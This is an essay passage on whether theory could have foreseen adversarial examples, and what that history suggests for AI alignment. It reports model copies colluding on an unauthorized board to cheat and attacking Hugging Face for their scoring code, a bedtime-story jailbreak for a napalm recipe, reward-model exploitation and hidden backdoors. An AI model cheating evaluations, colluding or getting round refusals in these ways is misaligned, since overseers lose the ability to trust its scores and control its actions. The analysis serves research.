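Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had originally intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and have a solution that carried over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions just trained models on the perturbations used in the test, and they didn't seem to carry over. He still thought such work could be useful basic research. Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, also separated the research problem from the practical threat, and said that journalists and policymakers often confuse the two.

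Small perturbations make errors unambiguous, which is a big advantage for research, because a change too small to see can't alter what a picture shows. The background attack on MNIST would instead need a perturbation set that is something like "all images that still show this 3". The 2026 theorems on robust learning cover any perturbation set, but someone has to specify it first. A rule that decides which images still show a 3 would already be a perfect classifier of 3s, which is what the learner was supposed to find.

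### Did the discovery have to come from real systems?

Perhaps theory can only explain failures after people have found them. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) takes a similar view of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His *AI Alignment is the Default* criticizes *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Decker doubts that researchers will find anything deep without working with the systems themselves. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of crashes. Engineers find a cause such as metal fatigue, require inspections for it, and go on to the next problem. He adds that people who theorized about AI in the 2000s identified the basic problem but failed to anticipate machine learning.

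The discovery of adversarial examples fits Decker's description fairly well, though he was not writing about them. Szegedy and colleagues found them by experimenting on trained networks, and most of the theorems came at least four years later.

But working with real systems had not been enough to expose the problem. Researchers had trained small networks on MNIST since the 1990s, and those networks very probably had adversarial examples too, because even linear classifiers did in 2013. Ordinary test images didn't reveal them, and random noise wouldn't have either. Finding them required searching for the worst input near each image, which nobody would do without first thinking that it might matter.

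The comparison with aviation works less well for what happened after the discovery. Inspections can make crashes from metal fatigue rare, but after thirteen years of work, image classifiers still have adversarial examples. Decker also mentions redundancy, which is most useful when parts fail independently. Neural networks often fail on the same altered images, so averaging twelve of them in 2014 gave little protection.

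Scott Alexander replied to Decker with a thought experiment on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Decker falls into Hell, where slow but powerful demons enslave him and beat him whenever they catch him making a mistake. He soon behaves well. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength, and expect to fix any new problems by beating the copies too. Alexander argues that correcting problems as they appear may stop working once AI systems are stronger than the people who correct them.

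He describes an incident from July 2026 as evidence that AI failures are unlike metal fatigue. OpenAI was testing copies of its models on hacking exercises. More than a thousand copies used an unauthorized message board to discuss ways to cheat. Several hundred then joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the code that scored them.

The history of adversarial examples can't settle this part of the argument. Image classifiers don't resist correction, and a wrong label in a laboratory harms nobody, so researchers could safely find the problem late and work on it for years. Alexander is concerned with failures that might not leave that much time. If he is right, an early warning from theory would be more valuable, though no easier to produce.

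Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested a middle course in a 2016 essay, which Morgan S (2026) reprints in part in *Prosaic AI alignment*. He thought people might build very capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas, in which case researchers could already start work on aligning it. He rejected the attitude that "we'll know how to cross that bridge when we come to it". Adversarial examples are some evidence for this approach. Linear classifiers, small networks that classify digits, and large models such as CLIP are all vulnerable to them, so someone who had understood the problem in a linear classifier in 1995 would have learned something about models built decades later.

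### Would a better definition have helped?

Another possible lesson is that the field needed more basic theory, namely a definition of what people wanted from image classifiers. The classical guarantees were correct, but they bounded only average error, and people also wanted similar pictures to get the same label. On this view, more work on the existing theorems could not have supplied the missing definition.

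Zack Davis makes a similar point in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) when he explains the work of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. He compares the network to a program that passes all its tests but doesn't do what its developers wanted. In that case, the program isn't at fault, and the developers should have written better tests.

This reasoning favours agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to clarify basic concepts, such as what an agent is, instead of studying particular systems. Olsson noticed similar confusion in how people justify agent foundations and research on adversarial examples. In both fields, it is often unclear whether someone is working on an intellectual puzzle or a step towards a practical goal.

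*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that we will never know that we have solved alignment and will only observe that things keep going well. Researchers can get stronger evidence about image classifiers. Cohen and colleagues can certify, with a small and known chance of error, that no change up to a certain length to a given image will alter a classifier's answer. They could prove this because they had stated exactly which changes count. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what an aligned system must do.

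However, the lack of a definition doesn't explain why the discovery came so late, because Dekel and Shamir had a usable definition of robust error for deleted features in 2008, along with a guarantee. Most learning theorists took up the subject only after the experiments of 2013 gave them a reason to. The dispute over small perturbations also shows that researchers can adopt a new definition and still be unsure whether it is the right one. The theorems built on the old definition are still useful, because they describe how well a classifier does when nobody tampers with its inputs.

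Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of foundational work on AI safety, made a more specific prediction in a 2018 comment that Davis quotes. He expected networks trained by ordinary gradient descent to keep having "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but get answers people did not intend. He doubted that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them, or that anyone would have a competitive training method without them by the time people tried to build human-level AI with gradient descent. Christiano replied that a large enough network with enough data would probably become robust through adversarial training.

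The prediction came more than four years after the discovery, so theory did not come first. Since then, robust accuracy has risen with more data and larger networks, as Christiano expected. The law of robustness also supports his guess that robust networks must be larger, at least when they fit noisy training labels. But robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people's robust accuracy with current methods would take far more computation than is practical. So far, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's doubts about computing power, although a better training method could change that.

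Davis leans towards Christiano's side because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to withstand changes with a Euclidean length of up to 10, then looked for changes of length up to 30 that altered the classifiers' answers. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The crafted changes also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. Robust networks therefore share some of their remaining weaknesses with human vision, but the experiment doesn't show how many others they have that people don't share.

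### Is alignment a larger version of the same problem?

Stanislav Fort (2024) argues in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* that defending image classifiers against attacks and aligning general AI are the same kind of problem. In both, people try to teach a machine something they can't write down, such as how they recognize a tortoise or what they value. The machine then agrees with them on almost every test. But in a high-dimensional space, failures can be too rare to meet by chance yet numerous enough that anyone who searches will find one. Tests on a fixed set of inputs miss such failures, so Fort wants tests in which someone looks for them. He thinks researchers should solve the problem for images first, because it is more limited and already has good benchmarks.

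Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gave alignment researchers nearly the opposite advice in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). Researchers in his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. He urged his audience to choose problems that don't include adversarial examples, because otherwise "you're going to lose".

Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that Carlini and his collaborators had shown by 2018 to be weaker than reported. In the talk, Carlini broke another, which had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. The defended network was 92% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and when its inventors attacked it, its accuracy on the images they tested rose to 100%. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction raised accuracy, following it in the opposite direction should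 lower it. He changed one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Such mistakes happened even though image defences are comparatively easy to check. Anyone who can train a network with gradients can also use them to attack it, and Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence worked. He expects language models to be harder to check. Nobody knows how to write a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text is also made of separate symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly as they can adjust a pixel. Carlini accepted that this might make text easier to defend, but he thought nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

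Carlini's description of the field's progress is a little harsh, since the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising after 2020, though much more slowly than before. Still, the best network fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack, in a task that he says any five-year-old can do.

Whether alignment includes the problem of adversarial examples depends partly on the method. Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, note that most proposals use a helper model to train or check the main system. One common method trains a helper to predict how people would rate an answer, then trains the main system to produce answers the helper rates highly. If the helper gives high ratings to some bad answers, the main system can learn to produce them without any human attacker. Gleave and McLean consider this risk high, but low to medium for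 tools that only inspect the main system, because training doesn't directly reward answers that fool those tools.

They also doubt that greater ability will remove the weakness. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, lost 97% of its games to an adversary trained with less than 14% as much computation. The two estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. These personal estimates help explain why the two prefer alignment methods that still work when a helper has flaws, a preference closer to Carlini's advice than to Fort's.

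Fort's comparison is convincing as an argument about testing, but it is less clear that a solution for images would help with alignment. As a reader noted under Davis's post, adversarial training relies on the rule that a slightly altered image keeps its original label. Developers have no such rule for predicting how people would judge an unfamiliar situation that a powerful AI system might bring about. Asking people each time would be slow, and their judgements might have adversarial examples of their own.

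### Did the theory of 2018 foresee crafted prompts?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around the refusals with crafted prompts. Carlini gives the example of a user who asks for a napalm recipe and says their mother used to read it to them at bedtime. In other attacks, an algorithm finds a string of text to add to the end of an ordinary request.

The theorems that Schmidt, Bubeck, Tsipras and others proved in 2018 didn't predict this. They assume an adversary who receives an ordinary input with a known label and can change it only slightly. But someone writing a prompt can write whatever they like, and there is often no single correct answer to compare the model's reply with.

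Gilmer and colleagues came closer, because their list includes attackers who can submit any input. But their examples were phones and voice assistants, and they classified attacks rather than proving a theorem. A reader in 2018 could have concluded from the work on images that a model's good behaviour on typical prompts would be weak evidence about its behaviour on the worst ones. This warning would have been useful, but it came from experience with real classifiers at least as much as from theory.

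Theory has come first in a related area. In 2022, cryptographers proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that nobody can feasibly detect by querying it.

### How much can one case show?

The episode shows that a classifier with a correct guarantee and an excellent test score can still have a failure close to almost every input. It also shows that theorists can do useful work before a failure appears, since Dekel and Shamir had already proved a bound on one kind of robust error. And finding a failure doesn't always lead to a quick fix, even when thousands of researchers work on it.

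The episode is much weaker evidence about how often theory will predict failures in time. Adversarial examples come up in this discussion because theory missed them. If a theorem leads engineers to avoid a bad design, there is no failure to write about, so such cases are easy to overlook. Theorists also had only about a year to give a warning, between the rise of deep networks and the discovery of adversarial examples. To estimate how often theory predicts failures early, researchers would need to compare many failures, including those avoided because someone predicted them.
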